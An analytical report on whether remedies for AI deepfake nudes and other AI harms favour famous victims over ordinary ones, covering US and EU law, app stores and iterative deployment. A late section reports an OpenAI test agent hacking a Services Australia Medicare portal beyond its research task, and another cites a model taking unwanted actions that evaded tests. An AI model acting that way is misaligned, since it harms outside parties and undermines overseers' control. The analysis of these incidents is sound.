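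The survey figure is also uncertain, because it depends on what children knew and were willing to tell an interviewer. The true number may be higher, although some children may have counted a crude edit or a rumour. UNICEF USA describes the survey as part of a larger, ongoing study. Still, the news stories could come close to covering most of the victims only if the American rate were a very small fraction of the rate elsewhere.

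A harm that was never recorded may still have been corrected, but nobody has counted how often a school or a platform quietly deals with a fake, so the 5% in the example is invented.

### Is attention really the problem?

Wide circulation is itself a harm, so some of what looks like a preference for famous victims is an effort to stop the spread. But views and press coverage are separate things, and in the Oversight Board's pair of cases Meta relied on the coverage. In the disaster study, attention also had an effect when the harm stayed the same. The point about circulation applies more to takedowns than to source fixes, because whether a company should repair a tool depends on how many people the tool is hurting in total, and a single famous picture is weak evidence of that.

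Child abuse images are harder to reconcile with the claim. The law treats them as an emergency regardless of who the child is, and both Meta's reporting system and the Badajoz court gave them special treatment. The second half of the claim is therefore false as a statement about all external channels. A weaker version may still hold, in which severity matters when it moves a case into a different legal category but much less within a category. For example, a report desk that gives priority to pictures of children may still treat a boy who has targeted one girl the same as a boy who has targeted thirty.

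Unknown people have sometimes drawn enormous attention too. Francesca Mani went from a New Jersey classroom to the White House. Her case shows that people who aren't celebrities can get a response, but it still fits the claim that institutions select for visibility, because she had become visible before the politicians acted. The Almendralejo case fits that claim as well. Such cases show that fame is only one way to get attention, and that a determined parent can be another.

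The objection about vendors is the most damaging. If responsive companies happen to be the ones with famous victims, their faster fixes will be wrongly attributed to fame. With Grok, where the company was the same for everyone, famous victims got no faster fix. None of the AI cases rules out this objection for source fixes. It is weaker for takedowns, since Meta was responsible for both of the pictures the Oversight Board considered, but both pictures were of public figures.

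### The data that would decide it

Platforms already hold most of the data needed to test whether visibility matters more than severity. A researcher would take a random sample of all reports of intimate images, including those closed automatically before anyone read them, and ask independent reviewers to rate the severity of each. The reviewers should work from written descriptions that omit the victim's name and the outcome, because they would recognise a famous face such as Taylor Swift's in the images and might be influenced by knowing who got help. The researcher would also need the number of views and press mentions at the time of each report, and the number of days until each remedy.

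*Auditing Executive Discretion* proposes a model for this kind of checking in government, in which reviewers examine samples of officials' decisions instead of waiting for someone to challenge one in court. It borrows the method from judges who decide a sample of claims in large class actions and fraud cases. Such an audit would be what McCubbins and Schwartz call a "police patrol", and it would find victims who never complained.

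It would still miss people who never reported anything. A household survey like UNICEF's could reach some of them by asking children who found a fake whether they told anyone and what happened next.

To test whether press attention speeds up corrections, researchers could compare how long similar reports wait in ordinary weeks and in weeks when other stories, such as the Olympics, fill the news. If reports waited longer in the busy weeks, attention would be the likely cause. Eisensee and Strömberg published a daily measure of news pressure for others to use, but it ends in 2003 and would need updating. People also post more during big events, so the queues may get longer for everybody. Copyright complaints could serve as a check, because they come with a legal duty to act and don't depend on the press. If they slowed down just as much, the delay would be due to a backlog.

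The first half would be wrong if equally severe reports took equally long to resolve regardless of audience size or amount of coverage. The second half would be wrong if, among adult victims with equally small audiences, the worst pictures reliably came down first. Source fixes would need a separate study with companies as its subjects, because a company may receive thousands of reports for each change it makes to its product.

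## Do remedies won in prominent cases reach everyone else?

Even if politicians respond mainly to well-known cases, the rules they pass can protect people nobody has heard of. The best example is the Take It Down Act, a US law that Elliston Berry and Francesca Mani helped promote. Since 19 May 2026, it has required platforms to remove a reported intimate image within 48 hours, whoever is in it. But there is still no public data on how long removals take, and nudify apps remain easy to find despite new laws and lawsuits against them.

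### What the Take It Down Act requires

The Act's criminal provisions took effect when President Donald Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. National Law Review's *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect* (2026) explains that they make it a federal crime to knowingly publish certain intimate images without the consent of the person shown, or to threaten to do so. For a deepfake of an adult, prosecutors must prove that a reasonable viewer could not tell the picture from a real one and that the person shown did not agree to its publication. They must also prove that publishing it harmed that person or was meant to, that the picture is not a matter of public concern, and that the person had not voluntarily exposed the same thing in public or commercially. For a picture of a child, prosecutors need only prove that the defendant knowingly published it and meant to humiliate or harass the child, or to arouse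 someone.

The Act covers distributing intimate images but not making or possessing them, as Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*. A man who makes a fake nude of a colleague and keeps it to himself does not break this law, although he may break a state one. Other federal laws do forbid making sexual images of an identifiable child. An ordinary swimsuit photograph probably doesn't count as intimate under the Act. Many of the pictures Grok made in January 2026 showed women in bikinis, including the one Jane Doe sued over, so the Act might not have helped those women even if its 48-hour rule had already applied.

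That rule took effect a year after the signing. It applies to services open to the public that mainly carry material from their users, and to any that regularly publish non-consensual intimate imagery. Broadband and email providers are exempt. The person in the picture, or someone acting on her behalf, can ask for its removal. The request needs a signature, enough detail to find the picture, contact information and a statement that she believes in good faith that it was not consensual. The platform then has 48 hours to take the picture down and must make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies it knows about.

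This is an improvement for ordinary victims. When the Michigan researchers tested X in 2024, federal law backed only copyright complaints, and only those worked. Federal law now also backs reports of non-consensual nudity. The required contents of a request don't include official identification, which X demanded at the time. In the United States, a friend can also make a valid request if the victim has asked her to, even though Meta's own rules would not count the friend's report as evidence.

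### Whom the US government has acted against

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the removal rule. On the rule's first day, the FTC (2026) opened a website where victims can complain about platforms that ignore them. The week before, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had written to 15 large companies, including Meta, Snapchat and X, to remind them of the deadline. On 20 May the agency sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudify tools but did not name them publicly, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026).

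In the letters, the FTC threatened penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. The violation it described was that the sites gave victims no way to request the removal of pictures. Under this rule, a nudify site could add a request form, honour the requests and go on selling fake nudes. The letters were only warnings, and the FTC stated in them that it had not formally decided that anyone had broken the law.

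By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the FTC had sued a platform under the Act. In September the agency was still advising victims on how to report a platform that had missed the deadline (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). The lack of known lawsuits could mean that the large platforms are complying, that investigations take longer than six months, or that the agency has other priorities.

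Prosecutors have done more. In April 2026 James Strahler, a man from Columbus, Ohio, became the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act. He had sent numerous women harassing messages with real and fake nudes of them. Law360's *Ohio Man First To Be Convicted Under Anti-Revenge Porn Law* (2026) reports that he pleaded guilty to publishing digital forgeries, cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. He had used more than 100 AI models, according to the Office of Rep. María Elvira Salazar, who sponsored the Act in the House. 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reports that a court later sentenced him to 15 years in prison. He had also made AI images of boys from his community. The sentence covers all of his crimes, so it doesn't show what a court would impose for a single fake nude.

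As far as the reports show, Strahler's victims were ordinary people, but the first website domains that the government seized under the Act carried fakes of famous women. In June 2026 American authorities took over CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which had published hundreds of thousands of images and videos of actresses, athletes, journalists, legislators and heads of state. Italian police had alerted the Americans, who shared evidence with France, where police arrested someone in Nice, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey. The seizure worked as a mass takedown, and none of the women had to report her own pictures. This method can't remove a fake shared in a school group chat, because there is no domain to seize.

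In October the FBI also sought control of two sites accused of selling real, stolen nudes of young women and girls. The allegations illustrate why removal requests can only protect people if the platform is honest. RadarOnline's *FBI Moves to Seize 'Nude Leaks' Sites* (2026), a tabloid account of the court papers, reports that the sites let victims request removal but required them to send a picture of themselves and photo identification. Investigators say that one of the sites later sold material it appeared to have removed, along with copies of the victims' identity documents.

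### Are pictures coming down faster?

Indicator checked 16 apps and platforms three times in the week before the deadline, and by 19 May it had found some way to report a deepfake nude on all of them except Apple's App Store. Some of the reporting methods were hard to use. Bluesky appeared to accept reports only from people with an account, and no option inside the Snapchat app mentioned deepfakes. X, which had ignored the Michigan researchers, now offered a reporting option that named the Act.

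How long a victim waits after filling in the form is unknown. On the day of the deadline, Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* urged companies to cover the Act in their transparency reports. Ferguson had already asked them to give each request an identifying number and to tell people the outcome, according to Mondaq's *May 19 Deadline For TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*. Companies that do this will have the records to calculate removal times, and victims will be able to prove when they complained. Repeating the Michigan experiment would also show whether X now treats the two kinds of report alike.

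*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tracks how people who make and share fakes reacted on three forums from November 2024 to September 2025, before the 48-hour rule began. The House of Representatives passed the Act on 28 April 2025, and MrDeepFakes closed a week later. The study examines whether these events discouraged people elsewhere or merely moved them to other forums.

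Posting on such sites rises and falls for many reasons, so they had to estimate what would have happened without the House vote. For each section devoted to fakes, they built a weighted mix of the same site's other pornographic sections that had matched its ups and downs before the vote, and compared the two afterwards. A 4chan board for sexual requests, which averaged roughly 10,300 posts a week, received about 3,300 more a week than predicted. On another forum, the section for fakes received 737 more posts a week and 111 more newly active contributors.

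Relative to earlier prediction errors, the rise on the 4chan board was larger than any change on the comparison boards. But the test included only ten boards, so the 4chan board would rank first by chance one time in ten. On the other forum, the increase started in March, before the House vote. The researchers suggest that users may have anticipated the law, or that British rules that took effect that month contributed.

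These results show that the vote and the closure did not stop people from posting fakes. They are weaker evidence that users moved from one site to another. AI image tools were improving quickly in 2025, which would increase requests for fakes but not for other pornography, and the comparison can't remove that effect. The Act's removal rule might also work better once in force than it did as a prospect, although the researchers saw no sign of takedowns on these sites.

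The most important finding for ordinary victims is that 4chan users often asked for fakes of girlfriends, wives, colleagues and classmates. The researchers read the text of 1,000 opening posts and classed 86.1% as requests for AI fakes. Most of the targets seemed to be private people, and closing a site known for celebrity fakes did little to help them. On one of the other forums, posts in the celebrity category fell below the predicted level, but chance could explain the drop, and users may just have stopped using that label.

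### Would platforms remove too much?

Critics of the Act worry more about careless removals than slow ones. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, told Indicator that the Act would lead platforms to "shoot first, ask questions never". A platform risks a large penalty if it leaves up an illegal picture, but it is protected if it removes a legal one in good faith. With 48 hours to decide, the safest policy is to delete whatever anyone reports.

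Pfefferkorn worries most about sex workers who willingly post pictures of themselves, transgender people, and political speech that the government dislikes. Trump lent support to critics' concerns when he told Congress in 2025, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too." Pfefferkorn also expects uneven enforcement, with X facing few consequences because it is close to the administration. If she is right, protection may depend on which platform carries the picture, for famous and ordinary victims alike.

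The Act's supporters can point out that it requires a signature and a statement of good faith for each complaint, and that most satire and political commentary contains no nudity. In an essay written before the Act passed, Indicator shared many of the critics' fears but doubted that Trump needed this law to influence platforms, since Meta had changed its moderation to suit him before he took office.

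These are good answers to the claim that the whole idea is censorship, but not to the worry about malicious complaints, since someone with a grudge can sign a false statement. But people can copy a fake nude many times during a longer review. The law accepts some wrongful removals to prevent that. Whether that is a good trade depends on the number of wrongful removals, which nobody outside the platforms can count. Tech Policy Press' *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Is US Law* argues that abusive requests could also discredit the Act with the public, and calls for companies to be more open about how they handle complaints. Publishing removal times and the number of successful appeals would help both sides.

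### The bill that followed the Swift pictures

Taylor Swift's case did more to prompt another bill, the DEFIANCE Act, which senators introduced on 30 January 2024, six days after the fakes of her began spreading widely on X. It would let people shown in sexual deepfakes sue those responsible. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro list it among the bills Congress failed to enact that year. The Senate passed a new version in January 2026, during the Grok scandal, but the House must pass it too, and Mani has kept campaigning for it.

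Within a week, a star's case led to the introduction of the DEFIANCE Act, which would give victims a right to sue. But a bill that schoolgirls had campaigned for, which requires the removal of pictures, became law first. This may have less to do with the victims than with the bills' contents, because a right to sue and a duty to remove pictures attract different opponents. The DEFIANCE Act would also help ordinary victims less than the removal law, because they often don't know whom to sue.

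### Laws against the tools

A ban on the tools could protect people before anyone makes a picture of them. The European Union's ban applies from 2 December 2026. It forbids companies to sell, or people to use, AI systems that generate realistic images of an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent, according to the text quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). It also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban covers general tools too, because providers may not offer a system in the EU without adequate safeguards against such pictures, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

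Prominent victims probably helped bring about the EU ban on sexualized deepfakes. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which summarises a Politico report, links the ban to outrage over Grok's images, including a fake of the Swedish deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini. Members of the European Parliament also had a personal reason to care. According to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), a German think tank, Agora Digitale Transformation, listed fifty of them who appeared in deepfake pornography. But the law they passed covers a pupil in Almendralejo as fully as a deputy prime minister. It may even cover the pupil better, since a bikini picture like Busch's doesn't obviously show intimate parts.

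On the first day, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible, according to the same think tank. One day is too short to judge a law, but the enforcement system is also incomplete. Fifteen months after the deadline, Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed the national authorities meant to enforce the AI Act, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments.

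Heavy fines also have little effect on a company nobody can find, and Spain's data protection agency could not find the owner of ClothOff. The European Commission therefore began with identifiable companies, asking Apple's App Store, Google Play, Google Search and Meta on 2 December what they were doing to keep nudify apps from spreading (The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026)). Victims can also complain to the authorities or go to court themselves.

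British lawmakers have chosen a narrower test, based on a tool's purpose rather than everything it can do. In England and Wales it was already an offence to share an intimate image without consent, and a 2025 law dealt with creating one. Mai and colleagues explain that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 adds offences for image generators made to produce child abuse material or non-consensual nudes. Testing for purpose protects the developer of an ordinary photo editor, but it also gives the seller of a nudify app a reason to call it a photo editor. Mai and colleagues say there is still no settled technical way to tell whether a model is specialised for abuse.

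Minnesota's law applies whatever a service's purpose is. It prohibits anyone who controls a website, app or other service from letting users nudify a picture of an identifiable person, unless doing so takes substantial human skill. This could cover Grok as well as ClothOff, and in July 2026 xAI sued to block the law as unconstitutional. Masnick (2026), who has no sympathy for nudify apps or Elon Musk, thinks xAI has a good case because the law is much too broad. Whoever wins, the lawsuit shows a drawback of relying on vendors that regulators can reach, since those vendors can also afford to fight the rule in court.

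San Francisco's 2024 suit against nudify sites led to settlements and closures, and the city has since moved to force Apple and Google to remove dozens of apps, according to International Business Times Australia's *Hundreds of Innocent-Looking AI Apps Secretly Hid Sexual Deepfake Tools*.

### App stores and advertisements

Apple and Google already prohibit nudify apps, so in theory everyone has had this protection for years. In an October 2026 investigation, the Tech Transparency Project set up two accounts with each company for a fictional 13-year-old boy, one with parental controls and one without. Together, the four accounts gave access to 135 apps that undressed people in photographs or put them into pornographic scenes. Parental controls did not block dozens of these apps. Both stores also showed the boy advertisements for such apps.

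Together, the 135 apps had 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue. Those totals are a poor guide to how many people make fake nudes, because the researchers' searches included ordinary terms such as "AI photo editor" and many customers may never have made one. But they show that some of these apps are large businesses, and the stores take a commission.

Google told the group that it had suspended apps that broke its rules and restricted related searches. Apple said that it prohibits nudify apps and removes developers who break the rule. Both companies do act when someone gives them a list of apps. In January, the group had found 55 such apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store. Apple removed 28 of them and later restored two after the developers changed them (Arora, 2026, *AI “Nudify” apps are still slipping through Google and Apple’s app stores*). After another investigation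 in April, Apple removed 15 and Google seven (International Business Times UK, *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*). By late September, Apple had removed 25 more, but the deleted apps still worked on phones that already had them.

In early November, WIRED published research by AI Forensics on a network of more than 400 apps and websites that secretly offered sexual deepfakes while posing as everyday AI tools, such as pet-photo editors and language tutors. The group found 27 of the apps on Google Play in September, with more than 350,000 downloads. At one point the network registered about 30 new app websites a week. Apple removed 19 apps after WIRED contacted it. Google had already removed most of those in its store.

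Since January, Apple has removed 87 apps after four outside investigations, assuming no app was counted twice. Apple presumably finds others itself, but this pattern looks a lot like the treatment of individual pictures. In both cases a general rule exists, but in practice an outsider has to find and report each violation. At 30 new websites a week, the network could replace 87 in under a month.

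Meta has tried to stop nudify apps from reaching customers. In June 2025 it sued Joy Timeline HK Limited, a Hong Kong company that it said was behind a group of these apps called CrushAI. The company had run more than 87,000 advertisements on at least 135 Facebook pages, according to The Next Web (2026). The suit came five months after a 404 Media report. Within about a week of Meta's announcement of the suit, Bellingcat's *Meta’s Suit Against Hong Kong Firm Was Just the Beginning* (2025) had linked two more companies to the same apps.

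The advertisements continued in 2026, and many came from repeat offenders who were easy to detect, according to Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year*. Katie Paul, who runs the Tech Transparency Project, accuses Meta of tolerating them for the revenue. Meta says it works aggressively against such apps, and it took action against 11,600 advertising accounts and 15,000 pages linked to the network that AI Forensics found. In 2025, it had reportedly banned a company tied to that network from advertising (ETV Bharat's *Over 400 Hidden DeepFake Apps Bypass Apple And Google Safety Checks* (2026)).

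### What a victim still has to find for herself

Some of these remedies work without the victim's help, while others don't begin until she has found a picture.

| Remedy | Who can benefit | What the victim has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 48-hour removal in the US | anyone shown in an intimate image on a covered platform | find the picture and report it to each platform |
| Matching bank, such as StopNCII's | anyone with a copy of the picture | find it once and submit its hash |
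| Seizure of a website | everyone shown on that site | nothing, if police already know of the site |
| EU ban on tools | everyone, if authorities enforce it | nothing |
| Removal of an app from a store | people whom new customers would have targeted | nothing, but somebody has to find the app |

Even with the 48-hour rule, Nora, the invented fifteen-year-old, has a lot to do. Her mother can file the report, and the platform should then look for identical copies, but it doesn't have to look for edited ones. Other platforms don't have to act until they get their own requests. The right form can also be hard to find. Rachel Keels, a student at Cornell Tech, found that ads for paid services can push the platforms' free forms down the search results.

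Some of those services may leave victims worse off. In October 2026 the FTC obtained a court order stopping Digital Forensics Corporation, an Ohio firm. The agency alleges in its complaint that the firm charged victims of sexual blackmail between $1,499 and $20,000 for help it often failed to deliver. The firm's lawyers oppose the order. The FTC relied on older consumer laws and cited a USA TODAY investigation, according to Money Talks News' *Young Men Were Sextorted*.

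Software could do the searching instead. YouTube has a likeness-detection tool that scans new videos for the faces of people who have enrolled and lets them request removal. Famous people got access first. In December 2024, YouTube announced that it would test the tool with actors and athletes represented by the talent agency CAA. In October 2025, it began offering the tool to members of its Partner Program, which is for creators who earn money from their channels. Meta also started with famous people. In October 2024, it said it would use face recognition to protect about 50,000 public figures from scam advertisements that used their pictures, a different problem from fake nudes.

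There are decent reasons for starting with famous people. Celebrities are frequent targets of fake endorsements, and a company can test a new system on a few thousand well-known faces before it handles millions. Offering the service to everyone would also mean collecting face data from everyone who wanted it, and the Oversight Board rejected automatic face matching for sexual fakes partly because of privacy. But a film star already has fans, an agency and reporters who will tell her about a fake. The colleague or classmate in a 4chan request needs a tool that searches for fakes of her much more, and under YouTube's 2025 terms she would have needed a successful channel to get one.

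## What does the gap imply for the case for iterative deployment?

Companies that release AI in stages rely on hearing about its faults. If they hear mostly from people who have an audience or know a senator, they will learn of some faults late or never. The case for iterative deployment therefore holds up fairly well for faults that annoy users or show up on the developer's own servers, but it is weak for harm to ordinary non-users, and weakest where the vendor makes money from the harm.

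### Learning from real use

In June 2020, OpenAI began letting outside developers build on its language model GPT-3, and it prepared for political disinformation and malicious software. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes other misuse that was more common than the company expected, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. The company had also capped the length of the model's answers to hinder propaganda, but a pilot study showed that the cap had little effect on rule-breaking. OpenAI's case for iterative deployment began with unexpected findings like these, which would have been hard to make without customers.

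A year later, OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) that it had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before release but could not predict every abuse. It offered its most capable models through its own services so that it could watch for misuse and act on it. It also wrote that everyone affected by AI, which would include non-users, should have "a significant say" in how it develops.

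By 2025 OpenAI had built this into a general view of progress. It had once expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, to arrive in a single jump, so it treated early systems with great caution and at first withheld GPT-2, the model before GPT-3. Now it expected a series of steadily more useful systems, each with lessons for the next. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who co-wrote the 2022 statement, accused the company of rewriting its history. According to Fortune (2025), he thought the new position favoured releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Such evidence would be especially slow to gather for a harm scattered among people who don't use the product.

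The newest and most persuasive example comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes how the company gave some of its own staff access to a model that could work alone for long periods. The model took unwanted actions that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, improved its monitoring and then restored limited access. Iterative deployment worked as intended here, but conditions were unusually good because the people watching the model worked for the company that could change it.

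The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a related conclusion for different reasons in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did, which gives institutions time to adjust. They doubt that anyone can identify most risks before a system is in use, so they recommend resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They would also put the main defences against misuse outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish marketing from phishing, but an email filter can catch the phishing.

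Fake nudes fit this account only partly. A model has no way to check whether a woman in a photograph has consented, but it can often detect a request to undress her. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes, so they needn't object to laws against tools that make fake nudes.

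### What has to go right

In either version, correcting a fault after release requires five things:

1. Somebody notices the harm.
2. The news reaches someone who can repair the cause.
3. That person or company has a reason to repair it.
4. The repair protects other victims too.
5. It comes before the damage is unacceptable.

Modest disadvantages at several steps can produce a large gap. Suppose that when an unknown person is harmed, there is a 50% chance that somebody notices, a 50% chance that the news then reaches the right company, and a 50% chance that the company then sees a reason to act. The chance of all three is about 13%. If publicity raises each chance to 90%, the chance of all three is about 73%. These numbers are invented, but a gap like this can appear without anyone deciding that famous people matter more.

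### Which steps fail for unknown victims

The most obvious weakness in the case for iterative deployment is that developers may not notice harms to non-users. OpenAI came close to saying this in 2022, when it acknowledged that what helps a user can harm society and asked what kinds of incidents it might be failing to detect. Its example of such a conflict was automated copywriting, which could help the people who publish the text while filling the internet with poor information.

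Engineers normally try a design, see what goes wrong and try again. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth explains how a fault can stay hidden even when a company is trying to remove it. He imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers write programs that fail silently, so the dashboard improves while customers have as many problems as before, and over time probably more.

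Something similar can happen without anyone intending it. After xAI imposed limits in January 2026, Grok's public posts on X improved, but people could still make explicit pictures in its separate app. Anyone who judged Grok by those posts would have overestimated the improvement. Likewise, the filter on Brian Hood's name stopped the false story about him without changing the model, so it removed a sign that the model invented such stories.

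Wentworth's example of leaded petrol is closer to the position of non-users. Lead made engines run more smoothly, so drivers had no complaint. The harm became apparent only after decades of large-scale use, and it reached people who had never bought petrol. Still, his contrast between worlds where the process works and worlds where it fails is too sharp for fake nudes. Researchers, parents and some victims knew about them for years, but each knew only a small part of the problem, and few could change the tools.

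News of the harm often fails to reach someone who can act. Narayanan and Kapoor compare cars with social media. When a car fails, people can usually trace the crash to the product, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still disagree about what harm social media feeds have caused, and regulators have been slow to respond. The harm from a fake nude is as clear as the harm from a car crash, but the girl it depicts usually can't tell which product made it.

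A company's incentive to correct harms depends mostly on its business. OpenAI found that its customers much preferred models that followed instructions well and were less likely to produce harmful or incorrect answers, so making its models safer was often profitable too. ClothOff, by contrast, would lose profit by making its product safer.

The fourth step in the argument, that a repair protects other people, holds up best. A company that stops its tool from undressing people in photographs protects a pupil in Almendralejo as well as a famous singer. The exceptions are narrow remedies, such as the block on videos of Martin Luther King Jr. They matter most when a company can satisfy the person complaining without fixing the underlying fault.

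Whether a correction comes in time depends on whose harm counts. Society has survived fake nudes and can still correct its mistakes, as the case for iterative deployment predicts. But a fix six months later comes too late for a girl whose classmates have already saved the picture. UNICEF estimates that there are 1.2 million child victims a year in 11 countries, so each month of delay means about 100,000 more. Under iterative deployment, some people suffer the harm that everyone else learns from. Users at least get a product in return and can stop using it, but the children in UNICEF's survey had no such choice.

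### How an optimist could reply

A company needs only one good report to find a fault. If Grok will make fake nudes of Taylor Swift, an engineer who fixes that fault protects everyone. People make fakes of celebrities early and in large numbers, and fans and reporters are watching, so a celebrity case may be the quickest way to discover a fault that also harms unknown victims. Waiting for a representative set of complaints would only delay the fix.

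Relying on famous victims to reveal faults works when famous and unknown people are exposed to the same ones, and often they aren't. Designer and Sora could depict a celebrity from a text prompt alone, while fakes of unknown people come from tools that accept a photograph. No celebrity is known to have been wrongfully arrested after a face-recognition match, so famous victims haven't revealed that problem. A company can also ignore a clear warning. The Verge showed in August 2025 how easily Grok's safeguards failed, and xAI set its first real limits five months later.

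An optimist might add that laws did follow. Two schoolgirls who were unknown in mid-2023 helped to pass a federal law by May 2025, and the European Union's ban on the tools took effect in December 2026. Few legislatures move faster than that, and they may write better laws after seeing real cases. A law drafted in 2018 to address face-swapped videos of actresses might have missed nudify apps.

But the American removal rule began only in May 2026, 31 months after the school in Westfield learned of its case. DeepNude had already shown that people would use these tools for abuse, so legislators didn't need thousands of new victims to learn it. Real use teaches most about faults that nobody has foreseen, like the medical spam of 2020. More victims of a fault that everyone can foresee add little knowledge. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor's 2026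 follow-up for the Knight First Amendment Institute, discusses why governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience.

Responsible vendors have a better record. Microsoft changed Designer and OpenAI withdrew the Sky voice within days. Companies that depend on their reputation seem willing to repair a tool once they know about a fault. We don't know how quickly they would do so for an ordinary victim whose family wrote to the support desk. The best-documented quick repairs all involved famous people, and Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who was not famous, says he got a template answer.

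The most important reply is that the laboratories arguing for iterative deployment don't run most nudify apps. OpenAI is defending a practice for systems that it operates, monitors and can change quickly, so the conduct of a nudify app like ClothOff doesn't refute that practice.

That is right for OpenAI's own products, and nobody should blame its release policy for Almendralejo. But xAI is a laboratory too, and it ran Grok itself. Some nudify apps also start from a model that another developer gave away. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't monitor how they use it or take it back, and can learn from the abuse only through other people's reports. OpenAI recognises part of this problem, and wrote that anyone who shares a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, should consider how a malicious person could modify it.

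Narayanan and Kapoor see advantages in open models, which keep power from concentrating in a few companies and help researchers study risks. These benefits are substantial, but the women in the pictures bear a large part of the harm, and any defence of open release has to take that into account.

### The agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, broke into a website of Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance programme Medicare. Services Australia was a non-user because it hadn't bought the agent or asked it to do anything. OpenAI hadn't released the agent to the public.

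Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents that a minister gave to parliament. OpenAI had asked an AI agent to research medical spending in an internal test that ran without the usual safeguards of its public models. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then hacked into the Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the portal doesn't hold individual private data.

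Services Australia didn't notice the breach. OpenAI found it by 12 August, while reviewing billions of past test and training runs for misbehaviour, and emailed the agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. (Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from 18 June, the American date.) The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, which attracted hoaxes and which staff checked once a day. Staff found the email about a day and a half later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email was sent.

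This case supports the optimists in one respect. OpenAI searched its records and found a harm that the victim had missed, even though nobody had complained and no reporter was asking. It could do this because the agent ran on OpenAI's own systems, and it had a reason to because no customer wanted the agent to break into anything.

OpenAI then took at least 29 days to tell a large government agency with its own security team. It told ITPro that it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking was reasonable, since a false alarm would waste the agency's time, but OpenAI could have sent a short warning first and the details later. On 16 September it published six reports of misbehaving models without mentioning this case. Tom's Hardware explains that OpenAI puts cases affecting outsiders on a slower track for security reasons. Publishing a weakness before the owner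 has repaired it can help attackers, which is a good reason to delay a public report but not to delay telling the owner privately.

The response was fast once the breach became public. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 23 September, having already complained to Sam Altman. On 10 November, seven weeks later, his government promised a dedicated AI regulator, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Albanese called the direct effects minor but argued that a similar incident elsewhere could be more serious, so the government had good reason to treat the breach as a warning. But a government that is itself the victim can act without first finding a senator to take up its case, and thousands of children had suffered graver harm from fake nudes without prompting such a quick response.

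### Larger dangers

An AI disaster that killed many people at once would get attention whoever the victims were, but only after they had died. Wentworth observes that large organisations hide problems all the time and that the public sometimes learns of them only through a disaster. He thinks humanity has survived this because its mistakes have not yet been powerful enough to kill everyone. We can learn little about that kind of danger from the slow response to unknown victims of fake nudes.

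The gap is a better guide to harms that accumulate from many small cases than to a single catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor consider an AI catastrophe caused by misaligned goals speculative. If AI develops as they expect, they worry more about entrenched discrimination, the erosion of trust, mass surveillance and other harms that build up across society. Each victim may have only a small or doubtful grievance, and no single case may be newsworthy. The risks they take most seriously are therefore among those news coverage is least likely to detect. They recognize that incident databases share this weakness, and they recommend early-warning systems and mandatory reporting of adverse events.

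Wentworth worries about human extinction, which others think is far less likely, but he also suggests that a technology could make people more stupid or aggressive over decades, as lead did, before anyone identified the cause. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can therefore agree that we need signals of harm that don't depend on a visible victim.

How far the comparison extends depends on who wants the harmful behaviour. Nobody at OpenAI wanted an agent to hack Medicare, so the company looked for such behaviour. Behaviour that users enjoy or vendors profit from, but that harms scattered non-users, is much more like a nudify app, and the developer may have little reason to look for it.

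### Signals that don't depend on attention

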